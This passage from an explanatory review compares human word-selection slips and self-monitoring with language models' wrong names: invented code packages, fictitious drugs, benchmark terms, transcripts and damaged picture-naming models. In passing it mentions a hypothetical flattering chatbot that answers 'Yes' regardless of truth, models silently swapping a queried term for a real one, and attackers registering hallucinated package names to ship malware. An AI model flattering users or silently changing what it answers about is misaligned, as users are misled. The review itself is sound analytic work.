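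Oppenheim and Nozari (2021), in *Behavioral interference or facilitation does not distinguish between competitive and noncompetitive accounts*, then compared two selection rules directly. Both rules repeatedly multiply the activations by 1.01 until a word reaches a threshold of 1. The non-competitive rule counts only the leading word's activation, while the competitive rule counts its lead over the runner-up:

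$$t_{\text{non-competitive}} = \log_{1.01}\frac{1}{a_{\text{leader}}} \qquad t_{\text{competitive}} = \log_{1.01}\frac{1}{a_{\text{leader}}-a_{\text{runner-up}}}$$

Suppose the leader has an activation of 0.8. Under the non-competitive rule, selection takes about 22 steps regardless of the runner-up's activation. Under the competitive rule, it takes about 36 steps if the runner-up's activation is 0.1 and about 92 if it is 0.4.

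Despite this difference, both rules slowed the naming of related words in the simulated experiment, and the delay grew with repetition. Both could also speed up naming for words that share a setting, such as "cow" and "tractor", if the setting helped retrieval only when the previous word had already brought that setting to mind. Oppenheim and Nozari (2024) again found that the two kinds of rule produced the same pattern of results. Whether naming slows down or speeds up is therefore not evidence for or against competitive selection.

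*Lexical selection in language production* offers more evidence against the competitive view. It proposes that speakers choose the first word to reach a fixed threshold, and it predicts that people will produce an object's most common name faster if the object also has a strong second name. Two experiments confirmed this prediction, whereas a competitive account would predict a delay.

Learning also helps explain which wrong word comes out. Oppenheim describes studies in which people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, repeatedly named small sets of related pictures. They made more semantic errors on these sets than on mixed ones, and the difference grew with each round. Patients who had just correctly named a pig, a dog and a goat were more likely to call the next picture, a horse, a "dog" than a "pig". This pattern depended on how many pictures had come in between,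 not on whether the next one appeared after one second or five. Leftover activation should fade with time, so lasting changes in the connections explain these errors better.

Language models learn in a similar way, but only during training. The standard training method raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the scores of the most probable alternatives fall the most. When a deployed model answers questions, its connections normally stay fixed, so a recently mentioned name can influence the next answer only by being in the model's input.

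### A close race and an outright win

An intruder can beat its target narrowly or by a wide margin, and any measure of confidence will differ considerably between the two cases. Suppose a language model has to name the president of France and chooses among the target "Macron", the intruder "Mitterrand" and two other names. The scores below are invented.

| | Macron | Mitterrand | Each other name | Entropy |
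|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race: score | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 | |
| Close race: probability | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 1.3 bits |
| Outright win: score | 3.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | |
| Outright win: probability | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.2 bits |

In the close race, a program that always picks the most probable name writes "Macron", while one that samples names according to their probabilities writes "Mitterrand" 38% of the time. Either way, the uncertainty is visible in the probabilities, because no name has much more than half the total and the entropy is well above zero (four equally likely names would give 2 bits). If a change in wording swapped the top two scores, "Mitterrand" would become the most probable name, but the probabilities would show the same uncertainty.

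When the wrong name wins outright, the scores show no sign of uncertainty. If "Macron" had scored 7.0 and "Mitterrand" 3.0, instead of the reverse, the entropy and the winning probability would have been the same, so neither can be used to detect the error.

Part of this apparent certainty comes from the exponential in softmax, which turns a lead of 4 points into odds of about 55 to 1. Luce's plain ratio would give "Mitterrand", with a score of 7.0 out of a total of 14, a share of only 0.5. How certain a choice looks therefore depends on the formula as well as the scores. This comparison doesn't show that human selection leaves more evidence of uncertainty, because activations and scores aren't on the same scale.

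In one model of human naming, waiting for low entropy doesn't prevent substitutions. Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Naming Performance Through Laterally-Connected SOMs*, simulated Spanish-English bilinguals naming pictures. Activation spreads over maps of words and meanings, where nearby units excite each other and distant units inhibit each other. The simulation produces a name only when entropy falls below 2.6, and gives no answer if time runs out first.

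In one English test, it still gave the name of another member of the same category, such as "cat" for "dog", on 5.0% of items, compared with 4.3% for the 12 people in the matching group. The threshold is fairly loose, because six equally likely words have an entropy of about 2.6 bits. It may therefore have let through some errors where the wrong word was only slightly more likely than the alternatives. In other errors, the wrong word may have been so much more likely that a stricter threshold would also have missed them.

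### How speakers catch their own slips

Speakers catch many of their own substitutions, so they must have some signal that a word is wrong. Willem Levelt proposed that they detect these errors with the same system they use to understand other people. *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* describes two loops in this theory. In the outer loop, speakers listen to what they have said aloud. In the inner loop, they attend to inner speech before saying it. Speakers who notice that the words differ from what they intended can stop and correct them.

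Nozari, Dell and Schwartz (2011) proposed that speakers can also detect errors without listening, and Nozari (2011), in *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?*, set out the case. Their monitor measures conflict between the possible responses while the speaker is still producing the word. Burgess and Nozari calculate conflict from the gap between the two most active words when selection occurs:

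$$\text{conflict} = \ln\frac{1}{|A(\text{cat})-A(\text{dog})|}$$

Conflict increases as the gap shrinks. In 50,000 simulated trials, average conflict was 2.6 standard deviations higher for errors than for correct words. If conflict followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, this difference would give an AUROC of about 0.97.

The result partly reflects how the simulation produces errors. It always fully activates the features of the right word, and in these trials another word can win only through noise. When an error occurs, the right word is therefore usually close behind, and the wrong word rarely, if ever, wins by a wide margin.

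Burgess and Nozari also used the model to simulate corrections. The model produces the most active word at step 20, and activation continues to spread. If a different word is most active at step 25, it replaces the first. This corrected 76% of errors but also replaced 1.8% of correct words with wrong ones.

Even that small share is a problem, because most words are correct. At the model's error rate of about 2%, 10,000 words would include about 204 errors. The check would correct 155 of them but spoil about 176 correct words. When Burgess and Nozari allowed corrections only if conflict exceeded a threshold of 4.25, the check fixed 62% of errors and spoiled 0.7% of correct words. Over the same 10,000 words, that would be about 126 errors fixed and 68 correct words spoiled. Human speakers correct roughly 50 to 65% of their errors, according to the studies Burgess and Nozari cite.

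Burgess and Nozari also simulated what happens when learning favours the wrong word. In an earlier experiment, people described cartoons with sentences such as "The yellow curtain jumped over the brown window". They made more errors on the second object, because naming the first had made related words harder to retrieve, but they also corrected a larger share of those errors. When Burgess and Nozari shifted the connections towards the first object's name, the simulation made more errors too, but its correction rate fell slightly, from 62% to 59%. To match human behaviour, they had to strengthen the input from meaning whenever conflict had recently been high, which works only if that input represents the right object.

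The evidence from people is mixed. Burgess and Nozari report that studies of children, people with brain damage and second-language speakers support the conflict account. Roelofs (2020) defends Levelt's theory in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* and finds none of the three main arguments against it conclusive. The first is that listening to inner and spoken words at the same time should cause interference. The second is that some patients understand speech well but monitor their own poorly, while others show the reverse. The third is that an electrical brain response to errors occurs in many tasks besides speech, reportedly even when people aren't aware of the error. Even Nozari, Dell and Schwartz allow that speakers may use comprehension to check what they have said aloud, so the dispute is mainly about inner speech.

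The two monitors would perform differently on the invented French example. With scores in place of activations, the close race has a gap of 0.4 and a conflict of about 0.9, while the outright win has a gap of 4 and a conflict of about −1.4. A conflict threshold of 0 would therefore flag the close race and miss the outright win. A threshold low enough to catch the outright win would also flag every correct answer with a lead of 4 points or less. In the close race, the conflict monitor would raise the same alarm whether the program wrote "Macron" or "Mitterrand", because conflict doesn't depend on which name is correct.

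In a language model, this conflict signal provides no information beyond the token probabilities. With softmax, the difference between two tokens' scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so conflict is another measure of the leading token's margin over the runner-up.

A comprehension monitor could catch a wrong name even when that name easily beat the right one during word selection, because a speaker who means Macron can notice the mismatch on hearing "Mitterrand." Such a monitor can also fail, as when Biden corrected "Germany" to "France" but left "Mitterrand" uncorrected in the same sentence.

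### What a model could check a name against

A comprehension monitor needs an intended message to compare with the words. The philosophers of language Stone and Stojnić ask whether the sentences chatbots produce mean anything, and part of their argument applies here too.

Older text generators start from data and put it into words. If a weather simulation predicts 12 degrees and the written forecast gives 21, comparing the two reveals the mistake. Stone and Stojnić point out that chatbots generally have no such data to start from. Training rewards particular texts in particular conversations, and nothing guarantees that it consistently favours texts expressing one proposition over another. They imagine a flattering chatbot that starts its reply with "Yes" whether or not the user has guessed correctly. They add that forming an intention commits a person to something and rules out other options,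 and it isn't clear that a chatbot's way of choosing text involves any such commitment. They conclude that chatbots may well lack the intentions behind human speech.

Stone and Stojnić hold that chatbot output is meaningful even if no intention lies behind it, because intentions don't determine which word a person produces. Someone who means cats but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" has said something false about rats. The word is "rats" because the speaker's production system selected that entry. Stone and Stojnić argue that language models also select words from what they have learned, by a comparable process. On their account, a model's substitution resembles a human slip in how the wrong word is selected, but the model may have no intended message that the word fails to match.

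If so, "Pacific Ocean" is the wrong answer about the Java Trench only because the trench is in the Indian Ocean, and the model need not have represented "Indian Ocean" as the intended answer. When one answer clearly beats the others, the model would have no independent message to check it against.

One reply is that chatbots do have intentions. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever (2025), who regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires, don't explain what an intention would be in a system whose workings we know. This omission matters for error detection because a monitor needs some specific state to compare with the output.

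A better reply is that checking a word requires no intention, only some information about the right answer that survives the selection of the wrong one. When Simhi and colleagues shifted a model's internal activity, they corrected slips more often than errors caused by knowledge gaps, as one would expect if the model still had information about the right answer after some slips. But most slips stayed wrong, so the result supports this reply for a minority of slips at best.

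The user's question also remains available to the model, but it is a poor substitute for a speaker's message. A speaker about to say "Macron" has usually already identified the man, while a model asked for the president of France has only a description. To check the name "Mitterrand", the model has to use the associations it learned about French presidents. If those associations produced the error, the check may miss it.

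A model is better placed to get a name right when it summarises a document, because it is given the correct name, as a weather program is given the temperature. Stone and Stojnić note that supplying documents doesn't help a chatbot recognise what its user needs, but comparing two names is much simpler.

People don't always have a definite message in mind either. Upadhye and Futrell allow that a speaker may be unsure exactly what they mean and settle for a word that is easy to retrieve, so they don't assume that a correction is exactly the word the speaker first intended.

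People can also be mistaken about the person they have in mind. Stone and Stojnić imagine a game in which a friend gives a historical figure the invented name "Marion Starlight" and describes that person's life. The friend means Paul Barras, a politician of the French Revolution, but misremembers the facts and describes Robespierre. The friend wouldn't catch the error by listening to their own description, because it matches what they believe about Barras.

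## Near-miss names observed in model output

Researchers can collect thousands of errors by using software to check a model's output against a list of real names. This check misses swaps between real names, so the largest collections consist of invented names. The studies that do catch swaps are smaller, and in most of them the correct name was in the model's input.

### Invented software packages

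Programmers in the Rust language share code in packages called crates. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2,794 Rust programming tasks. They took some from GitHub projects and the question site Stack Overflow, and had a model write the rest from descriptions of popular crates. The resulting code referred to crates 48,494 times. In 22% of these references, the name was not on the researchers' list of real crates.

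About 45% of the missing names belonged to real parts of Rust that aren't crates, such as "thread", a section of the standard library.

Without those cases, Zheng and colleagues had 5,647 distinct names, which occurred 13,332 times. That is more than all the missing names in the main experiment, so the count presumably includes their extra runs with other model sizes and settings. They compared each name with the nearest real crate by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one name into the other. Turning "antazoline" into "naphazoline", for example, takes three edits: inserting an "n" at the front, changing the next "n" to "p", and changing the "t" to "h".

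About 41% of occurrences of invented crate names were within two edits of a real crate's name, and 86% were within five. In 33%, the model left out a hyphen, as in "httpresponse" for "http-response". Zheng and colleagues suggest that models join words with capitals, as in "HttpResponse", where crate names use hyphens.

Some of these apparent near-misses may be ordinary code. The researchers' software looked for crate names in front of a double colon, where programmers also write the names of types, the kinds of data a program handles. Rust programmers conventionally write type names as joined, capitalized words, and two more of the study's examples, "tokentree" and "genericarray", match real Rust types. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their software can mistake other identifiers for crates. Half of the ten most frequent names, including "trefcell" and "thashset", look like real Rust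 types with a stray "t" in front, which suggests a fault in the extraction.

The nearest real name may also be unrelated to what the model was writing. Zheng and colleagues pair "myenum" with the crate "tyenum", but "MyEnum" is an obvious placeholder for a type in sample code. People who analyse human slips can create a resemblance by choosing the most similar target, and this method has the same problem because it always chooses the most similar name.

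Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, shows how much such counting problems can matter. In April 2026, Churilov gave five models about 40,000 Python and JavaScript prompts each and at first reported 127 package names that all five had invented. A later check against the live package registries cut the list to 104. Most of the removed names came from correct code, because a Python package can have one name for installation and another for use. For instance, programmers install "PyYAML" but write "import yaml". The corrections together lowered each model's rate of invented names by about a fifth, to between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions.

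### Resemblance by chance

Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 were one edit away from a registered package. Churilov previously used a limit of two edits but dropped it as uninformative because 81 of the 104 names met it. Because the two registries hold about five million names in total, many strings will be close to a registered name by chance.

An eight-character name made of letters, digits and hyphens has about 620 possible neighbours one edit away and well over 100,000 two edits away. Accidental matches are rarer in Rust's registry because it is much smaller than JavaScript's, but the 41% figure for Rust uses the same two-edit limit that Churilov rejected.

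Neither study reports how often unrelated names would be this close to a real package name. A fair baseline would measure, in the same way, how close strings that nobody intended as packages, such as variable names in working programs, are to the nearest package. Without this baseline, the Rust figures show that invented names are often spelled like real ones, but not that the real names influenced them.

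Zheng and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study of Python and JavaScript, in which nearly half of the invented names were six or more edits from a real one. They suggest that Rust's more standardised naming keeps invented names closer to those of real crates. The difference could also come from their method, because they counted every reference in the code, including names that may have been types.

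Edit distance has another weakness, which Pelgrom and Grahn (2025), in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, noticed when they used it on models' mistakes in reading receipts. It ignores length, so a completely wrong short answer can score the same as a slightly wrong long one. They preferred Ratcliff/Obershelp similarity, which finds the longest run of characters that two strings share, then repeats the search on either side of it. If the runs contain $M$ characters in total and the strings have lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$, the similarity is

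$$\frac{2M}{L_1+L_2}$$

"Antazoline" and "naphazoline" share "azoline" and one earlier letter, so $M$ is 8 and the similarity is 16/21, or 76%.

| Pair | Edit distance | Ratcliff/Obershelp similarity |
|---|---|---|
| httpresponse, http-response | 1 | 96% |
| antazoline, naphazoline | 3 | 76% |
| cat, dog | 3 | 0% |
| Macron, Mitterrand | 7 | 38% |

Both measures are based only on spelling. Biden's slip would score as a poor match on either one, although the two men held the same office, and "cat" and "dog" would score as having no similarity.

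The researchers in the Rust study examined invented package names that appeared more than ten times. After they removed confusions with parts of Rust, 39% of the remaining names clearly belonged to another programming language or system, such as "queryparser" from Python. A model that writes one of these names may be producing one that suits the function but comes from the wrong language or system.

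Other wrong names may have originated with people. Churilov suggests that all five models could have learned the same wrong name from tutorials that refer to a package informally. If so, the models learned the wrong name as the package's name, rather than substituting it for the correct one.

Attackers can register a package name that models tend to invent and fill the package with malicious code. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names became real packages within about six months, and at least one contained malware. Once a name is registered, the same output refers to an existing package that the programmer doesn't want, and a check for nonexistent names no longer catches the error.

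### Drug facts that belong to another drug

The drug study by Mo and colleagues shows more clearly where the wrong information comes from, because researchers can trace the facts associated with a drug name. The team used a list of 655 standard parts of drug names, mostly endings, to compare made-up names like "dimicillin" with real drugs, such as ampicillin, and with nonsense names, such as "dimiglimto". They asked ten models whether each drug was effective for a particular condition.

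Models generally accepted the fictitious names more often than the pure nonsense, so the ending alone made acceptance more likely. A few models, including one trained further on medical text, accepted nearly everything.

In 31% of the 70 answers the researchers checked, every claim matched a real drug. Another 47% mixed such claims with invented ones, and 21% contained no traceable claims. The answers often presented the fictitious name as an alias or brand name of a real drug and then gave that drug's properties.

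These percentages cover only answers that treated the fictitious drug as real, so they don't show how often models make the error. A claim can also match many drugs. All penicillins kill bacteria, so the claim that dimicillin does too needn't come from one particular drug.

Hedging in the answers wouldn't have helped a reader spot the fictitious drugs. Gemini 3 Flash hedged in 2% of the answers that treated a fictitious drug as real and in 5% of its answers about real drugs. The figures were 27% and 28% for OLMo-3-7B, and 34% and 42% for the medical model Meditron3-7B.

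The study's examples with real drugs are closer to a swap of one entity for another. Besides confusing antazoline with naphazoline, OLMo mixed up facts about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug. It wrote that seliciclib was also known as ABT-199 and had succeeded in breast cancer trials, one of which it called "MONALISA". These details come from at least two other drugs: ABT-199 is an early name for venetoclax, a leukaemia drug, and the MONALEESA trials tested ribociclib. Seliciclib shares an ending with ribociclib but not with venetoclax, so similar names can explain only part of the confusion.

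To estimate how much a model relies on the ending, Mo and colleagues compared its response to four versions of each name. They kept or replaced the ending, and kept or replaced the stem, the part in front of it. The score for the ending is

$$\text{ending score} = \frac{p_{\text{real ending only}} - p_{\text{nonsense}}}{p_{\text{real name}} - p_{\text{nonsense}}}$$

In one task, $p$ is the probability that the model chooses the right definition of the drug. In the other, $p$ is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the drug treats a condition. The score is averaged over ten nonsense versions.

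In a hypothetical example, a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.1 for dimiglimto. The ending score is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. If "ampi-" with a nonsense ending gets 0.2, the stem score is (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.125. The remaining 0.125 is the whole-name score, which reflects knowledge that appears only when both parts are present.

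Antazoline had an ending score of 2.27 and a whole-name score of −1.52. An ending score above 1 means that nonsense stems with the real ending raised the probability of "Yes" more than the real name did. Minocycline and zolpidem had high whole-name scores, and Mo and colleagues judged that OLMo described both without borrowing from related drugs. But they chose these drugs as illustrations, so the contrast suggests a cause but doesn't show how often it applies.

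On the definition task, OLMo relied more on name endings for drugs that were rarer in its training text and more on whole names for common ones, though both correlations were weak (about −0.21 and 0.17). On the treatment questions, only the correlation for whole names held up. One reading is that a model with little information about a drug fills in what is typical of its class. The near-miss would then come from a knowledge gap, even though it looks like a slip between two similar names.

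### Silent substitution

*PhantomBench* contains 62,411 invented terms and names made by recombining parts of real ones, so there is often a similar real one that a model can answer about instead. Of the 109,573 initial candidates, 28% were discarded because the exact phrase appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

Some silent substitutions only correct the spelling, as when a model reads "constantflow element" as "constant flow element". Others replace the term with a different one. For example, when asked about "deathinducing excitation", a model may explain the death-inducing signaling complex, a group of proteins involved in cell death. The benchmark does not score these substitutions, because an explanation of something real might be accurate.

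That accuracy makes the switch hard to notice. A reader who looks up the explanation will find that it is true of something, and may miss that the name has changed. Some models make the switch openly, suggesting that the user made a typo and then describing the likely alternative. This gives the user a chance to object, and the benchmark counts it as declining to answer.

A model that declines to answer can still include errors in the rest of its response. The researchers read 64 responses in which models had declined, and found that 23 contained specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 included details that were false or referred to things that don't exist.

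Results for invented names may still partly apply to rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set, how often models declined to answer about invented names correlated strongly with how often they declined for rare real names (0.78), and much less with how often they declined for common ones (0.31). But these correlations only cover how often models decline, so they don't show that a model asked about a rare person or drug will substitute a similar one in the same way.

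### Wrong names when the right one is in the text

Models also get people's names wrong when they only have to read them from a text. For *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed more than 25,000 city council meetings in California. Software divided each recording by voice and numbered the speakers. The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Flash to work out each speaker's name from the transcript.

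To check the results, research assistants labelled 1,300 speakers by hand. For 960 of them, both the research assistant and the model gave a name, and the last names matched exactly 74% of the time. Many of the mismatches were harmless, such as a surname in one label and a full name in the other. In 125 cases, or 13%, the two names were completely different.

In 86% of those 125 cases, the model's name appeared elsewhere in the same transcript. Martin and Venugopal conclude that the model had mostly attached a real speaker's name to the wrong stretch of speech. That would mean the model gave about 11% of the 960 speakers the name of someone else mentioned at the meeting. The true figure could be lower, because the assistants also inferred names from the transcript and could have been wrong.

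These swaps between real people differ from the Java Trench error because the model had to match names to voices rather than recall anyone. A clerk often announces the next speaker, so a name can appear right beside the wrong person's words, although the study didn't test whether this caused the errors. The names in these pairs don't resemble each other because the researchers put obvious spelling variants in a separate group. That group had only 30 pairs, such as "Alvern" and "Alvord", and speech recognition errors may explain some of them. When a model works from a document, proximity in the text may therefore matter more than similarity between names.

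Models make a different mix of errors when reading receipts. Pelgrom and Grahn had GPT-4o and an open model, ARIA, read images of 3,000 Swedish receipts and extract five pieces of information from each, including the merchant's name. After they excluded mismatches they considered acceptable, such as a company name with or without "AB" (the Swedish equivalent of "Ltd"), 644 errors by GPT-4o and 4,858 by ARIA remained.

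The researchers sorted the errors by hand into misreadings, failures to find the requested item, and answers that seemed to come from the model's training instead of the receipt. Every misreading had a Ratcliff/Obershelp similarity of at least 60% to the expected answer, while every failure to find the item scored below 60%. This cutoff might help sort errors automatically, but the researchers acknowledge that the split is partly true by definition, since they classed answers as misreadings when they were nearly right. Blank answers also score zero, and 91% of ARIA's errors on the merchant's name were blank.

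Few of the errors involve the wrong merchant. GPT-4o made 87 mistakes on merchants' names, of which 35 were blanks and 37 were misreadings. It therefore gave a substantially different name on at most 15 of the 3,000 receipts, and the researchers attributed only two of its merchant errors to training.

The answers they did attribute to training were mostly numbers and dates. Of GPT-4o's 103, 85 had a similarity score of 60% or more. This does not necessarily show that the model replaced the right answer with a similar one, because strings in a fixed format resemble each other anyway. The dates 2024-03-12 and 2024-07-25 have a similarity of 80%, though they are more than four months apart.

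### Why the intruder won, and whether the model knew the target

In the transcripts and receipts, the correct answer was usually in the model's input, so a lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause. The studies of packages and drugs can't rule out that cause. A model that writes "httpresponse" may know the real crate and have misspelled it, may never have learned it, or may not have been naming a crate. To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask for the same name in other ways, as Simhi and colleagues did with trivia questions.

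OLMo's training text is public, so Mo and colleagues counted how often each of 653 drug names appears in it and found that 37 never do. An error about one of those 37 is probably due to a knowledge gap, but the model may still fail to recall a name that appears thousands of times.

Zheng and colleagues also asked three open models to check their own crate names and rewrite the code if a name seemed wrong, up to three times. The share of missing names fell by only two to three percentage points, from about 20%. The models may have failed to recognise most of their errors, or many of the flagged names could equally have been types or parts of the standard library, leaving no wrong crate name to replace.

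The output also doesn't show whether the wrong name scored only slightly higher than the right one. If near-ties caused most errors, sampling more randomly should change the error rate. In the Rust study, the rate for the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model stayed between 20.65% and 21.10% at temperatures from 0 to 5. That would fit wrong names that score well above the right ones, but the rate is suspiciously stable. A token that leads another by 3 points in the model's scores is favored 20 to 1 at a temperature of 1 but less than 2 to 1 at a temperature of 5, so the code itself should have started to become incoherent. Other sampling limits may have excluded unlikely tokens.

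Even a well-documented error can have several plausible causes. Antazoline and naphazoline have similar names and similar chemistry. Manufacturers have also combined them in eye drops, so texts about one often mention the other. A model could have confused them for any of these three reasons, and its answer would read the same in each case.

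## Whether models confuse names by sound or by meaning

It is hard to separate similarity in sound from similarity in meaning with drug names such as antazoline and naphazoline, but easier with picture naming. Someone shown a picture of a cat may make a semantic error ("dog"), a formal error ("mat") or a mixed error ("rat"). People with aphasia make all three kinds of error often enough for researchers to compare their errors with a model's on each picture.

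### Damaging a model that names pictures

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaVA 1.6, an open model that takes images and text, to 88 people who had aphasia after a stroke. The patients named 175 pictures over 1,007 test sessions, producing 165,375 scored responses. LLaVA received the same pictures with an instruction to name the object in one word.

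Undamaged, LLaVA names most of these pictures correctly. The researchers therefore added noise to its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, in one of its 40 layers at a time:

$$w' = w\,(1+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $w$ is a weight and $\varepsilon$ is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They varied $\sigma$ from 1.1 to 2.0 and the share of the layer they disturbed from 10% to 100%. They repeated every combination with 50 sets of random numbers, for about 37 million naming attempts in total. The damage to the chosen units is severe, since about 18% of the disturbed weights change sign at a $\sigma$ of 1.1 and about 31% do at 2.0.

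A classifier sorted LLaVA's answers into eight types. In a separate check, the classifier agreed with speech-language specialists on 89% of responses. For each type, the researchers ranked the pictures by how often patients gave that type of answer and again by how often LLaVA did. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

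The table also gives spectral flatness, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible words.

| Response | Example for a picture of a butterfly | Match with patients | Spectral flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | butterfly | 0.50 | 0.271 |
| Semantic error | moth | 0.32 | 0.385 |
| Mixed error | dragonfly | 0.41 | 0.388 |
| Unrelated word | hammer | 0.44 | 0.592 |
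| Formal error | buttercup | 0.11 | 0.648 |
| No response | (none) | 0.42 | 0.700 |
| Nonword that sounds like the target | flitterfly | 0.35 | 0.750 |
| Neologism, a made-up word that doesn't | skobel | 0.08 | 0.831 |

Six of the eight types, including correct answers, matched, but formal errors and neologisms did not. Yang and colleagues had predicted this from how LLaVA is built. Dell's model first selects a word and then assembles its sounds, and they argue that LLaVA has nothing equivalent to the second stage. Patients say "mat" for "cat" partly because many words sound like "cat", and there is no reason to expect a model that doesn't retrieve words by sound to go wrong on the same pictures. Rarity doesn't explain why formal errors failed to match, since they were more than twice as common as semantic errors (6.3% against 2.7%).

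A match means that patients and the model have trouble with the same pictures, but they may still give different wrong answers. Patients named the stethoscope correctly 16% of the time and LLaVA 24%, but the patients' most common error was a nonword, while LLaVA's was a semantic error. Leaving aside failures to respond, patients and LLaVA did not share a most common type of error on any picture.

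Some of the agreement between patients and the model may just reflect difficulty. Pictures that are harder to name should produce more errors of several kinds in both, which is how Yang and colleagues explain the match for nonwords. Formal errors would then be the exception because, in patients, they depend on how many similar-sounding words exist, and short, easy words tend to have the most.

The contrast between meaning and sound is also less certain than it looks from the correlations alone, because their 95% ranges overlap. The range is −0.04 to 0.26 for formal errors and 0.17 to 0.46 for semantic errors. When the researchers damaged only layer 19, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27. Picking the best of 40 layers inflates that figure, but it would still be hard to explain if there were no relationship at all.

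A more serious problem is that only one or two response types matched in each of four smaller models, which they tested with a second version of their software. The original LLaVA model did just as badly in that version, so they blame the software and not the models' size. Until someone finds out what differs between the two versions, only one of them supports the pattern of six matches and two failures.

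A companion study, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, July 2026), supports the narrower claim that sound-based errors are scarce in this model. It compared the proportions of each response type rather than responses to individual pictures. The analysis covered the 158 pictures that undamaged LLaVA named correctly and sorted responses into seven types, with nonwords and neologisms combined. The damaged model produced six of these types in proportions similar to those of 278 patients, and formal (sound-based) errors were again the exception. The patients averaged 20.3 formal errors on the 175-picture test, compared with 7.3 semantic errors and 1.6 mixed ones.

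They then looked for a damage setting to match each patient. Some setting came close enough on at least six of the seven types for 97.8% of patients, and on all seven for 79.5%. These tests were easy to pass because the search covered 200,000 runs, but simulated comparisons showed that matching each type separately by luck could not explain the result. The November prediction that LLaVA's formal errors wouldn't match the patients' deserves less weight, because the researchers already knew from the July study that LLaVA made few formal errors.

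The errors in both studies differ from a confident swap of names. The pictures show ordinary objects, so the errors replace one common noun with another. The model also named a ball correctly only 4% of the time across the damage settings, compared with 63% for patients, because it often failed to recognise the picture. Most importantly, the researchers caused the errors by damaging the model, and an intact model that answers "Pacific Ocean" may go wrong for different reasons.

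### Mixed errors and the shape of the probabilities

Mixed errors, which resemble the target in both sound and meaning, are the natural place to look for an influence of sound. In LLaVA, they appear to be semantic errors that sound like the target by coincidence, based on the shape of the model's probability distribution when it begins its answer.

To compute spectral flatness, Yang and colleagues take the ten highest token probabilities and divide their geometric mean by their ordinary mean:

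$$\text{flatness} = \frac{(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{10})^{1/10}}{(p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_{10})/10}$$

The flatness is 1 if all ten tokens are equally likely, and it approaches 0 as one token takes nearly all the probability. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.75 and the other nine share the remaining 0.25 equally. The ordinary mean is 0.1 and the geometric mean is about 0.039, so the flatness is about 0.39, close to the average for semantic errors. With the same simplified split, a top probability of 0.83 gives roughly the flatness of correct answers, and 0.54 gives roughly that of formal errors.

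Semantic near-misses therefore lie closest to correct answers. Yang and colleagues combined flatness with five other measures of shape, including entropy and the ratio of the top token to the runner-up, and calculated the distance between each pair of response types. They treat distances below 0.5 as overlap and above 2 as clear separation. Mixed errors were 0.28 from semantic errors and 2.80 from formal ones. If sound had helped select the mixed errors, one might expect them to fall between the two.

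The distances suggest something similar about formal errors, which were only 0.67 from unrelated words. When a damaged model can produce almost any word, some of its errors will share sounds with the target by chance. Such matches are likely because the classifier counts two words as alike if they share a first sound, a last sound, a stressed vowel or any two sounds.

This lenient rule also makes the number of mixed errors hard to interpret. At the setting where LLaVA best matched the patients, about 4.3% of its answers were semantic errors and 3.0% were mixed, so about 41% of its meaning-related errors also sounded like the target. LLaVA has no stage for assembling sounds, yet this share was higher than the roughly 18% among the patients in the July study. A few pictures may account for much of LLaVA's high share. For example, it almost never named the slippers correctly and most often gave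 a mixed error instead.

Words can also sound alike because their meanings are related. "Butterfly" and "dragonfly" both end in "fly" because both insects fly. As with the human errors from podcasts, the counts mean little without the rate expected by chance. Yang and colleagues base their claim that LLaVA has no excess of mixed errors on the shape of its probabilities, not on a comparison with chance.

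The shape figures also have a weakness, because they describe runs rather than individual errors. The researchers took every damage setting at which a given response was the most common and averaged the probabilities over the whole run, so the value of 0.385 includes correct answers and other errors. Mild damage leaves the probabilities peaked and produces semantic errors, while severe damage flattens them and produces neologisms, so the ranking may mostly reflect how severe the damage was. Semantic and mixed errors also tend to occur at the same settings (their rates correlate at 0.76), so their averages would be similar whatever caused the errors.

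The measures also miss anything that happens after the first token. If the tokenizer splits "butterfly" into "butter" and "fly", a model could start correctly and then write "cup". That formal error would be caused by a shared token rather than by sound, and the first-token probabilities would look like those of a correct answer.

A standard classifier could not identify the near-misses from the shape of the distribution. Given all six measures, it could pick out correct answers, neologisms and failures to respond, but it never labelled any response as semantic, mixed, formal, nonword or unrelated. The rarity of these errors probably contributed, since a classifier that always chooses the likeliest label can ignore a rare one even when the measures carry some information about it. But Yang and colleagues also note that a sharply peaked distribution can accompany either a correct answer or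 a confident semantic substitution, as in the invented example where "Mitterrand" is clearly the most probable name.

### Text-trained models still learn about sound

Yang and colleagues conclude that even the largest models trained on text don't capture competition between similar-sounding words. That conclusion is too general to draw from one damaged model with 13 billion parameters, and there is good evidence that text-trained models do represent how words sound.

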